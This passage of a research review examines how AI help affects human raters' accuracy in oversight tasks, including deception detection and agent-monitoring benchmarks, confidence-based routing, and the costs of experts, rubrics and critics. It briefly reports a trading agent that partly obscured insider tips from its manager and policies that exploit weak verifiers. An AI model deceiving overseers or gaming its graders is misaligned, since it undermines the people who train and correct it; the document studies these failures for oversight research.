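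The comparison with Jain and colleagues' raters is loose. The system argued for a conclusion, while the evidence display left raters to reach their own. The researchers had also removed the items that the system misclassified, so participants had little chance to learn to catch its mistakes. When participants judged items alone before talking to the system, their accuracy didn't change significantly over the month. Since everyone used the system, the study can't show the effect of practice alone.

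The improvement may also have causes other than learning. Raters who found the work difficult may have stopped coming back, which would raise the average without anyone getting better. Some may also have started using other AI tools, since they were free to search the web. Remembering earlier sentences probably explains very little, because a person who had rated 42 sentences and then rated another 28 from the full set would see only 0.6 of them again on average (28 × 42 / 1,918).

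To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign newcomers to practice with or without the assistant, then test both groups without it on new sentences. Whichever explanation is right, a test of an assistant on new raters may not predict its effect a few months later, so developers need to repeat the comparison as the raters gain experience.

### Newer models and specialist reviewers

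*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the closest replication, covers a wider range of tasks and gives routing much less support. Jain directed the study, which used questions about facts, specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the people were again non-specialists from Prolific. This time, the researchers set the routing thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on the remaining 952 questions.

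GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of these, the human majority on 49.9%, and the routed combination on 69.3%. The 0.4-point gain could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimate that a study of this size would detect a true effect that small only about one time in twenty. On factual questions that required web searches, which most resemble the original task, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%. That matches the 1.6-point gain in the first study but is only three questions out of 180.

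Even a perfect routing rule would have gained only 8.9 points, because the AI was wrong and the human majority right on just 8.9% of the questions. The actual rule achieved less than a twentieth of that gain. It relied on GPT-5-mini's reported confidence, which was often similar for right and wrong answers and, on the deception tasks, distinguished them no better than chance. Agreement among many attempts, the measure Jain and colleagues used, had worked better for their model, though Xu and colleagues found no advantage in a similar measure for theirs.

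Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 122 questions where the model's confidence was low. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points when the model's main answer was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not significant. They call this over-reliance, but people did no worse than without help, so the result does not meet Jain and colleagues' definition. The suggestions mostly helped people adopt correct answers and did little to help them catch wrong ones. People also tended to favor the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

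A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that people with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors even when their overall accuracy rose, and that routing added little on average. Sampura Research, a nonprofit whose founders left Google DeepMind to work on combining human and AI judgment, continues research on the approach with an initial grant of $11 million. Its first goal is to build better judges.

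Specialists may be able to use an AI's verdict and reasoning more safely. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among these claims and planted errors in four-fifths of the test claims. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

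The researchers then changed the specialists' task. Whenever an AI checker disagreed with a claim's current label, it submitted its own verdict with evidence, and a specialist decided which was better supported. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. The specialists saw a verdict and reasoning, the combination that misled Jain and colleagues' raters, but they also had an earlier label and rationale to compare it with. Reviewing the same claims again may also explain some of the improvement.

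The specialists' low initial score is also a reason to be cautious about reference labels that come from people. Jain and colleagues manually reviewed some of their fact-checkers' verdicts and found them very accurate, and single sentences from a chatbot are easier to check than research claims. But if the fact-checkers made mistakes, the crowd raters probably made some of the same ones. Those raters would then be scored as correct, and an AI that disagreed would be scored as wrong. This would matter most on the 280 low-confidence sentences, where part of people's 11-point lead over the AI could come from errors they share with the fact-checkers.

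## AI help on eight safety-related rating tasks

AI help can make raters more accurate on average but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues found this pattern across eight kinds of judgment that matter for AI safety, such as whether a chatbot is deceiving its user. With a model's help, raters' overall accuracy moved by two points or less, but they corrected far fewer of that model's errors.

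### The tasks and the raters

The researchers reviewed more than forty existing tests and kept eight. They wanted tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so they accepted a test only if a trial model scored below 70% on it. The results therefore describe AI oversight only on tasks that are hard for models.

| Test | Questions | What the rater decides |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | 1,227 | Which of four statements about a culture are true |
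| Attune | 800 | Which of two chatbot replies is better (the label is the original user's preference) |
| SafeAgentBench | 640 | Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse |
| Liar's Bench | 464 | Whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive |
| BBEH-Safety | 300 | The answer to a reasoning puzzle |
| FACTS | 300 | The answer to a factual question that usually needs a web search |
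| Diff-Aware | 120 | When law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently |
| SHADE-Arena | 106 | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously during a long task |

On these 3,957 questions, 416 people recruited through Prolific gave 35,613 judgments, some with AI help and some without. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also answered each question five times on their own, and again the most common answer counted.

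### Candidate answers and split tasks

Both kinds of help build on work by Xu and colleagues, whose participants tended to favor the first of two suggestions. Shi and colleagues had Sonnet propose up to three answers, each with a short reason. They shuffled the order and hid the model's confidence so raters would have to weigh the reasons. On a yes-or-no question, the rater saw a case for each answer.

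The other kind of help splits a question into parts. Gemini states the overall goal, lists the parts and answers each one several times. Where its answers mostly agree, it fills in the answer as a suggestion the rater can edit, and it leaves the uncertain parts blank for the rater. Gemini then either splits the unresolved parts further or combines everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

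Gemini states the goal because an earlier version strayed from it. Xu and colleagues' model split each question into about nine parts and sent a fifth of them to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages and 10 points on factual searches, but did not improve it on three deception tests. Each task had only about 15 questions. Given a conversation about gardening, the model sent people questions about gardening, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

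### Different mistakes

Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

On some tasks, the disagreements between Sonnet and people went mostly in one direction. On household tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet also wrongly judged that an AI trading agent had deceived its manager in 31 cases where people correctly judged the report honest. People made this mistake in only two cases where Sonnet did not.

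The 78.0% ceiling still overstates what people know. About half of the questions have only two possible answers, and random guessing on those would "correct" about half of the model's errors. Pairing a model that is right 65.3% of the time with a coin toss would give a ceiling of nearly 83%. A ceiling like this shows that two sources disagree, but only part of that disagreement is useful.

### Accuracy when the model is wrong

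An average can hide lost corrections. In an invented example, a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and raters answer the same questions, first alone and then with the model's help.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right, out of the 70 the model got right | 50 | 62 |
| Raters right, out of the 30 the model got wrong | 15 | 6 |
| Raters' overall accuracy | 65% | 68% |
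| Accuracy if someone always chose the right source | 85% | 76% |

The raters improved by three points, but the number of the model's errors that they could correct fell from 15 to 6. Raters who copied every answer from the model would score 70%, which is higher than the raters' score in either column, but they would correct none of the model's errors.

Shi and colleagues' results look much like this. The figures for questions that the model got right follow from the others.

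| Help | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Task split by Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

With Sonnet's candidates, the share of all questions on which people could correct the model fell from 12.7% to about 7%, and the ceiling fell from 78.0% to about 72%. The researchers also gave the eight tests equal weight, so the largest didn't dominate, and scored raters individually. Accuracy on the model's errors still fell by 12.6 points with the candidates and 10.8 points with the split tasks.

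Some of the lost corrections were presumably lucky guesses. Losing those still matters for training, because guessers make scattered errors, while raters who adopt a model's mistakes all make the same ones. If the assistant resembles the policy, training then rewards the policy for mistakes it already tends to make.

"Model wrong" means that Sonnet or Gemini answered incorrectly when working alone, not that a particular rater saw wrong advice. A model's own answer usually matches its advice, but on FACTS and CulturalBench the models could search the web only when answering alone. The table is therefore an approximate measure of how people respond to bad advice.

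### How raters came to adopt the errors

Shuffling the candidates did not stop raters from following the model. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who picked from the list chose the correct candidate on Liar's Bench, and 16% did on Attune. Raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so the written reasons probably persuaded them.

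In one case from Liar's Bench, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips. It told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted directly on them. The reference label is "not deceptive", because the agent disclosed the tips, and all three unassisted raters agreed. The assisted raters saw one argument that the agent was obscuring its real reasons and another that it had made a partial disclosure. All three called the message deceptive, although they were less confident on average than the people who had worked alone. (The label itself is arguable.)

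Splitting tasks into parts often left raters with little to do. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. The parts could also lead raters towards Gemini's own conclusion. One Attune question was about a writer who worried that streaming had changed the art. Gemini split the comparison into which reply validated the concern more fully, whether the two replies shared the same template text, and which was better overall, and it had already answered the first and last parts with "Option B". All three assisted raters chose B, while the original user and all three unassisted raters preferred A.

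Xu and colleagues found no such drift towards the model's errors when they split tasks into parts, but their paper is inconsistent about whether people saw the model's answers to those parts.

### Large gains and losses behind a small average

On Diff-Aware, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Unassisted raters answered 37.9% of the held-out test questions correctly, compared with 69.0% for raters given the candidates and 72.4% for those given the split tasks. Sonnet alone scored 84.5% and Gemini 72.4%, so help brought raters closer to the models' accuracy but not above it.

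Seeing the assistant's candidate answers lowered raters' accuracy on FACTS by 26.3 points. People working alone did well on these questions, probably by searching the web, although the researchers don't know who searched. The assistant had to answer from memory, and raters may have skipped the search because it gave them a plausible name. Giving the assistant a search tool might remove much of this loss.

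In the household robot tests, unassisted raters recognized 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. Raters who saw candidates recognized 81.2%, and those who worked on split tasks recognized 84.9%. Accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance. Averaging the results for safe and unsafe plans would give equal weight to rejecting a safe plan and accepting a dangerous one, even though the direction of the error matters.

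None of these comparisons is a randomized experiment. The researchers collected the data for each condition in a separate study in July and August 2026, with different people in each condition of a test, and have no record of random assignment. Some groups were also very small. Eleven people made all the unassisted judgments on SafeAgentBench, and 13 made those on Diff-Aware, so a few unusually good or careless raters could shift a result by several points.

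Such comparisons easily go wrong, and the researchers found and fixed two faults in theirs. Data from an earlier collection had given the unassisted condition about seven raters per FACTS question instead of three, and larger groups vote more accurately. On CulturalBench, the software had discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers for their formatting but almost none of the split-task answers, and this difference produced most of the apparent benefit of splitting. Differences of one or two points in overall accuracy therefore deserve little weight, but the fall in corrections is much larger and appeared with both kinds of help.

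### Choosing between the person and the model

Routing recovered almost none of the available corrections. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and human–model pairing. For each one, they reported whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, which should inflate the results. On average, routing still scored 0.3 points below using only the more accurate source.

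That average gives small and large tests equal weight. With all the test questions pooled, the best rule raised Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0% when the people had worked alone and to 67.5% when they had seen Sonnet's candidates. The ceiling with unassisted people was 79.1%.

Confidence was not a reliable enough sign that an answer was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini's. Agreement among the human raters was a weaker signal, at 64%. Some of the most important errors had no sign of uncertainty. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases where people were right, so a rule based on agreement kept Sonnet's answer.

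The researchers also had a model read each question and decide whether a human or the AI should answer it, using patterns of human strength from Xu and colleagues. On average, this did no better than always using the AI. On the three tests of deception and unsafe action, where a missed correction is most dangerous, both versions of this method and the agreement-based rule missed the same 59% of useful human corrections. On the other five tests, all three missed the same correction only 3 to 4% of the time.

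Assistance can also remove the benefit of correctly routing a question to people. In the insider-trading case, Sonnet's confidence was low enough that the question went to them. They would have answered correctly on their own but gave the wrong answer with assistance.

### Why fact-checking went better

Jain and colleagues had more success with both evidence-only help and confidence-based routing, at least at first. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Jain and colleagues' raters also did worse when the AI was wrong if they had seen its reasoning and verdicts. Both of Shi and colleagues' methods show raters conclusions, so they resemble that display more than the evidence-only display that worked.

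On many of these tasks, it is also harder for an AI to help by quoting evidence without giving a verdict. A web page can show whether a sentence about history is true, but a rater judging deception already has the whole conversation and needs help interpreting it. Shi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, developing help that focuses on evidence or asking for the rater's own judgment before showing any advice.

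The two studies also differed in which questions received help. Xu and colleagues gave help only on questions where their model was least confident, and unaided people did poorly on those questions too. Help may have done no measurable harm when the model was wrong because people would have answered few of those questions correctly without it. Shi and colleagues gave help on every question, including many that people could answer alone. A developer could test this explanation by withholding help on questions that unaided people usually answer correctly.

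### When experts lack a shared standard

Raters sometimes have to judge work that has no reliable reference label. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one such task at Anthropic, in which raters choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

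Researchers initially agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussion alone didn't help. Afterwards, agreement with the pair who had not taken part in the discussion was 49% overall, and it reached 68% only when a researcher reported strong confidence.

Baig and colleagues therefore built the test from confident judgments in which one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. On these unusually clear cases, other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

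If two judges are equally reliable and make independent errors, their agreement depends on *a*, the chance that each is right:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If raters are equally accurate and make errors independently, 77% agreement implies that each rater is right about 87% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then match the labels on only about 87% of pairs.

Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, matched 60%. Most of the others were close to 50%, and the lowest scored about 41%. Fable matched 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. This is probably because models gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question closely, although they were instructed not to. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by an average of 17 points on those 18 pairs. A policy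 trained on such verdicts could learn to echo the question instead of proposing better research.

The comparison between models and people is not quite even. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had talked to each other before settling their scores, while the models had not. One of the team agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either the people or the models had given a considered opinion.

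Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. A score below 50% may be bad luck, or the model may consistently prefer what the researchers dislike. There are too few labels to tell which.

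## What expert time, rubrics and critics cost

Specialists cost more per hour than other raters, a rubric takes hours to write, and a critic is cheap to run but gives raters more comments to check. Few researchers report what their experiments cost, so estimating the cost of catching one more error usually means combining a published effect with current pay rates. The estimate depends heavily on how often the policy is wrong.

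### Pay for specialists and other raters

Recruiters hiring experts to help train AI models advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. PYMNTS reported these rates, citing Bloomberg, in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Typical rates are much lower. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which collects listings from dozens of platforms, gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in December 2026. The site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* gives a median of $60 an hour for programming work.

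Pay also varies widely within a field. The table shows the lowest and highest platform medians in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Some of this variation comes from platforms hiring in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertises more than four times the pay of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. A high rate is therefore weak evidence that a rater knows more.

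*How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) puts pay for entry-level raters at $15 an hour, the low end of the range. Crowdworkers and specialists overlap, however. Mercor's job ad *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour but requires postgraduate study, or a degree and two to three years' experience. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS, and several of the studies of AI help recruited their non-specialists there.

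Raters may earn less than the advertised rates suggest. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the problems US data workers face. Developers presumably pay more than the advertised rates, since the platforms also need to make money.

Total spending is harder to establish. Lu, who writes for a recruiting company, cites a 2025 *Time* investigation that put each leading AI company's spending on human-generated training data at roughly $1 billion a year. He also cites an estimate of $3.77 billion for the whole data collection and labeling market in 2024. Four companies spending $1 billion each would exceed that total, so the estimates probably cover different things or the market grew quickly. Neither figure separates expert ratings from other work, such as writing example answers.

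### A second reviewer or a critic

Contractors for McAleese and colleagues took a median of about 50 minutes to review a program, which would cost about $50 at $60 an hour. A developer who wants to catch more bugs could pay for a second review or give the first reviewer an AI critic.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 programs have a serious bug. One reviewer finds 20 of the bugs, and a second reviewer finds 10 more. A single reviewer with a critic also finds 30, but spends 20 extra minutes checking four comments. The critic costs $0.50 per program, and its false alarms lead the reviewer to reject more good programs.

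| | One review | Two reviews | One review with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid time per program | 50 minutes | 100 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Cost of 100 programs | $5,000 | $10,000 | $7,050 |
| Bugs found, out of 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Good programs rejected, out of 60 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total wrong verdicts | 23 | 16 | 19 |
| Cost per additional bug found | | $500 | $205 |
| Cost per wrong verdict removed | | $714 | $513 |

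The critic looks far cheaper than the second reviewer if the developer counts only bugs. Its advantage shrinks if the developer also counts good programs that were rejected, and two more such rejections would make the second reviewer cheaper. McAleese and colleagues don't say how long reviews with CriticGPT took, so the estimate of 20 extra minutes could be much too high or low. In Saunders and colleagues' earlier experiment on summaries, contractors using a critic found more flaws in about the same time.

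The cost of finding each error also rises as policies improve. If only 4 of the 100 programs have a bug, a reviewer who catches half the bugs finds two for the same $5,000, or $2,500 per bug. The same reviewer would also reject about five good programs. A critic can help by choosing which answers people recheck. In OpenAI's check of "flawless" answers, contractors downgraded 24% of those a critic had flagged, compared with 6% in an unaided second look. At $50 a review, that is about $208 per downgraded answer instead of $833. These dollar amounts are only illustrative because most of the answers weren't code, and some downgrades may have been mistakes.

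### Speed and cost in the fact-checking study

In the first wave of Jain and colleagues' study, people without help completed 25.2 ratings per paid hour. In the second wave, the average was 14.2. The second wave used only the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower, and its average covers ten groups, including one that worked without help. Raters with the assistant also had an extra section of the tutorial to read. The drop therefore doesn't show that assistance nearly doubled the cost of a rating.

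Harder sentences can't explain the whole slowdown, though. When the raters later returned to the full set, they averaged 13.0 ratings an hour, with assisted and unassisted groups combined. They had also become more accurate, so they may have been taking more care. To measure how much assistance slows raters, researchers would have to compare assisted and unassisted groups on the same sentences in the same wave.

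Routing the 280 low-confidence sentences to people, with an average of 5.5 ratings each, would take 1,540 ratings. At $15 an hour, they would cost about $920 at the faster speed and $1,630 at the slower one. Routing to unassisted people removed 31 of the AI's errors, so removing each error would cost roughly $30 to $52. Having people rate all 1,918 sentences took about 800 hours, or $12,000 at the same rate, and was less accurate than using the AI alone.

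This estimate leaves out the cost of running the AI, which took nearly 96,000 runs with web searches (50 runs per sentence). It also assumes that routing works as well as it did in that study. In Xu and colleagues' replication, routing corrected only about four answers out of 952, so each correction would have cost far more.

### Writing a rubric

Zheng and colleagues' physicians needed 8 to 16 hours to write each case and its 30 criteria. At median platform rates for medical work, each case would cost about $300 to $2,900. Rejected drafts add to the cost. Shah and colleagues rejected nearly half of their clinicians' rubrics, so each accepted rubric took nearly two attempts on average.

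Developers can reuse a rubric, however, whereas a rating covers only one answer:

answers needed to break even = cost of the rubric / cost of rating one answer directly

If a physician earns $100 an hour, a rubric for one question that takes 8 hours to write costs $800, and a 10-minute rating of one answer costs about $17. The rubric pays for itself after 48 answers, not counting the cost of the verifier. A policy that generates 16 answers to each question, as in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, reaches 48 answers per question on its third pass through the questions. For a one-time evaluation of a few answers, direct ratings would be cheaper.

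Models can write rubrics for much less money. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, model-written rubrics matched physicians' rubrics only when the model had a reference answer to draw on, so developers may still need to pay someone for good answers. Model-written rubrics can also cause problems that appear only during training, such as the longer answers with more errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

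### The price of a stronger verifier

The price per verdict matters because training needs so many verdicts. One pass over 20,000 questions, with 16 answers to each and 7.5 criteria per answer, requires 2.4 million verdicts if the verifier checks each criterion separately. At invented prices of $0.0002 per verdict for a weak verifier and $0.002 for a strong one, the pass would cost $480 or $4,800. People who took 30 seconds per verdict would need 20,000 hours, which would cost $1 million at $50 an hour.

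Even the strong verifier is therefore cheap compared with people. But researchers repeat training many times with different settings, and each run must wait for the verifier's output, so a small, fast model saves money and time. A weak verifier's faults are also easy to miss at first, because early training with it can bring real gains, as it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

Developers can compromise by training with a weak verifier and checking its grades with a stronger one. If each training step grades 1,000 answers, regrading 300 answers every 25 steps adds only 1.2% to the number graded. This won't stop the policy from exploiting the weak verifier, but it can show the developer when to stop training.

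Training a model for the job may also cost less than using a larger one. McAleese and colleagues estimate, by simple extrapolation, that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much initial training compute to catch inserted bugs as often as CriticGPT did without its search step. The comparison favors CriticGPT, which was trained on bugs of that kind, and it leaves out what OpenAI paid contractors to insert and describe them.

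### Cheaper ratings with AI tools

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed published costs in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They built a newer version of the Skywork reward models using 26 million pairs of answers selected from public datasets. Fewer than 20 annotators checked a small share of the pairs. For each pair they checked, an AI model first wrote guidance on what a good answer should contain. The annotators could use search engines and other AI models, but had to make the final choice themselves.

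An experiment early in the project tested what this help added. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on each.

| What annotators had | Gain in the reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| The same, with AI-written guidance | 1.1 points |
| The full procedure, with search and AI tools | 3.2 points |

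The three sets of pairs could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, so the benefit of the written guidance alone is uncertain, though the gain from the full procedure is clearer.

Liu and colleagues also compared ways of labeling pairs that annotators had already labeled with these tools.

| Who labeled the pairs | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
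| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI models with human guidance and similar labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

AI models made the labels behind the 87% and 93% under human guidance, so these figures don't show how accurate people become with AI tools. They also measure agreement with the team's own earlier labels, not with an independent reference. If the tools had misled the original annotators, correct labels from a person working without them would count as errors. The examples given to the models came from the same collection of labels, so the models may partly have learned the annotators' habits.

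Each human-checked pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. If a five-minute pair cost $0.70, the pay was $8.40 an hour. At the median of $60 an hour for programming work, the same pair would cost $5. Some of the researchers also labeled pairs without pay.

Their sample budget is also too optimistic. It spends its full $50,000 on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each and 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each, then adds several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01 each, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars more.

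The savings come from getting more use out of human labels, since AI models couldn't replace them. After eight rounds, reward models trained on pairs filtered with human guidance averaged 79.0 points, compared with 74.2 when AI models alone filtered the pairs. A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with Liu and colleagues' finished reward model averaged 52.3 on four general benchmarks, compared with 49.0 when an older Skywork model supplied the reward. The two reward models had different training data and base models, so the annotators' tools may explain only part of the gain. The benchmarks also measure general answer quality more than correctness.

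To save time, Liu and colleagues sometimes had AI models judge whether an answer was correct before an annotator read it. Annotators could rely too much on these judgments, but the researchers did not test whether they caught the models' mistakes.

### Costs that don't appear in an hourly rate

Developers also have to check the raters, and comparing their choices with an expert's can take many samples. In the model in *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a careless rater guesses, while a careful one can still disagree with the expert because people have different preferences. When 90% of people prefer the same answer, careful raters agree with the expert 82% of the time and guessers 50%, so about 10 pairs are enough to roughly tell them apart. When only 70% prefer it, careful raters agree 58% of the time, and telling them apart takes about 156 pairs. If each pair takes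 five minutes of a $60-an-hour expert's time, that costs $780 per rater. The researchers propose checking whether raters agree with themselves instead. They also show that pay should rise steadily with measured quality. Quadrupling the number of checks then reduces the loss from imperfect monitoring to about a quarter of its previous level, compared with about half under an all-or-nothing bonus.

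Careful labeling is slow, too. The Skywork annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. A policy can change a lot in that time, so labels of its old answers may not cover the mistakes it makes now. Rubrics and critics can be used on new answers immediately, although a policy may learn to exploit them if they stay the same.

Specialists also can't cover every task, and raters don't always turn down work that is beyond them. McAleese and colleagues' contractors declined only 4% of programs, usually because the task was broken or not in English, but they sometimes lacked the knowledge to review the programs they accepted. The Skywork team discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't decide which answer was better, and more than 95% of its data is in English. These choices make labels cheaper and more consistent, but leave the reward model with less guidance on difficult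 judgments and other languages.

### Effects, costs and evidence

The effects in this table come from different tasks and measures, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The dollar figures for routing use the assumptions above.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist raters | On graduate-level science questions, specialists answered 65% correctly and skilled outsiders 34% | Median of $60 an hour for programming; up to $400 for some lawyers | Good for knowledge, weaker for rating; no comparison of trained policies |
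| More time to read the source | Accuracy on reading questions rose from 48% to 91% | About five times the paid time in Wen and colleagues' task | Same pool of workers, but the questions exaggerate the effect |
| Rubric written by physicians | Trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 23.9% to 34.8%, compared with holistic scoring | 8 to 16 hours per case in Zheng and colleagues' project | Small policy and AI grader; longer answers may hide new errors |
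| Rubric written by a model | Same comparison, from 23.9% to 35.9% | Little for the rubric, but it needs a reference answer | Same limits; often gives little weight to faults |
| Stronger verifier | In medicine, wrongful new credits stayed at 15–21%, compared with up to 65% for a weak verifier | A higher price on millions of verdicts | Clear trend, but models judged the verdicts |
| Critic for human raters | Contractors found 45% of planted flaws in summaries, up from 27% | Little extra time for summaries; unknown for code | Good for finding flaws; no clear gain in choosing between answers |
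| Evidence without a verdict | On difficult sentences, accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the AI was right and didn't change significantly when it was wrong | Unknown effect on speed | Random chance is possible; no significant gain with practiced raters |
| Routing by AI confidence | Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3% | About $30 to $52 per error removed | Threshold chosen on the same data; later gains were close to zero |
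| AI tools for annotators | Reward model gained 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 without the tools | $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with low or unpaid labor | One early experiment; policy training did not isolate the tools |
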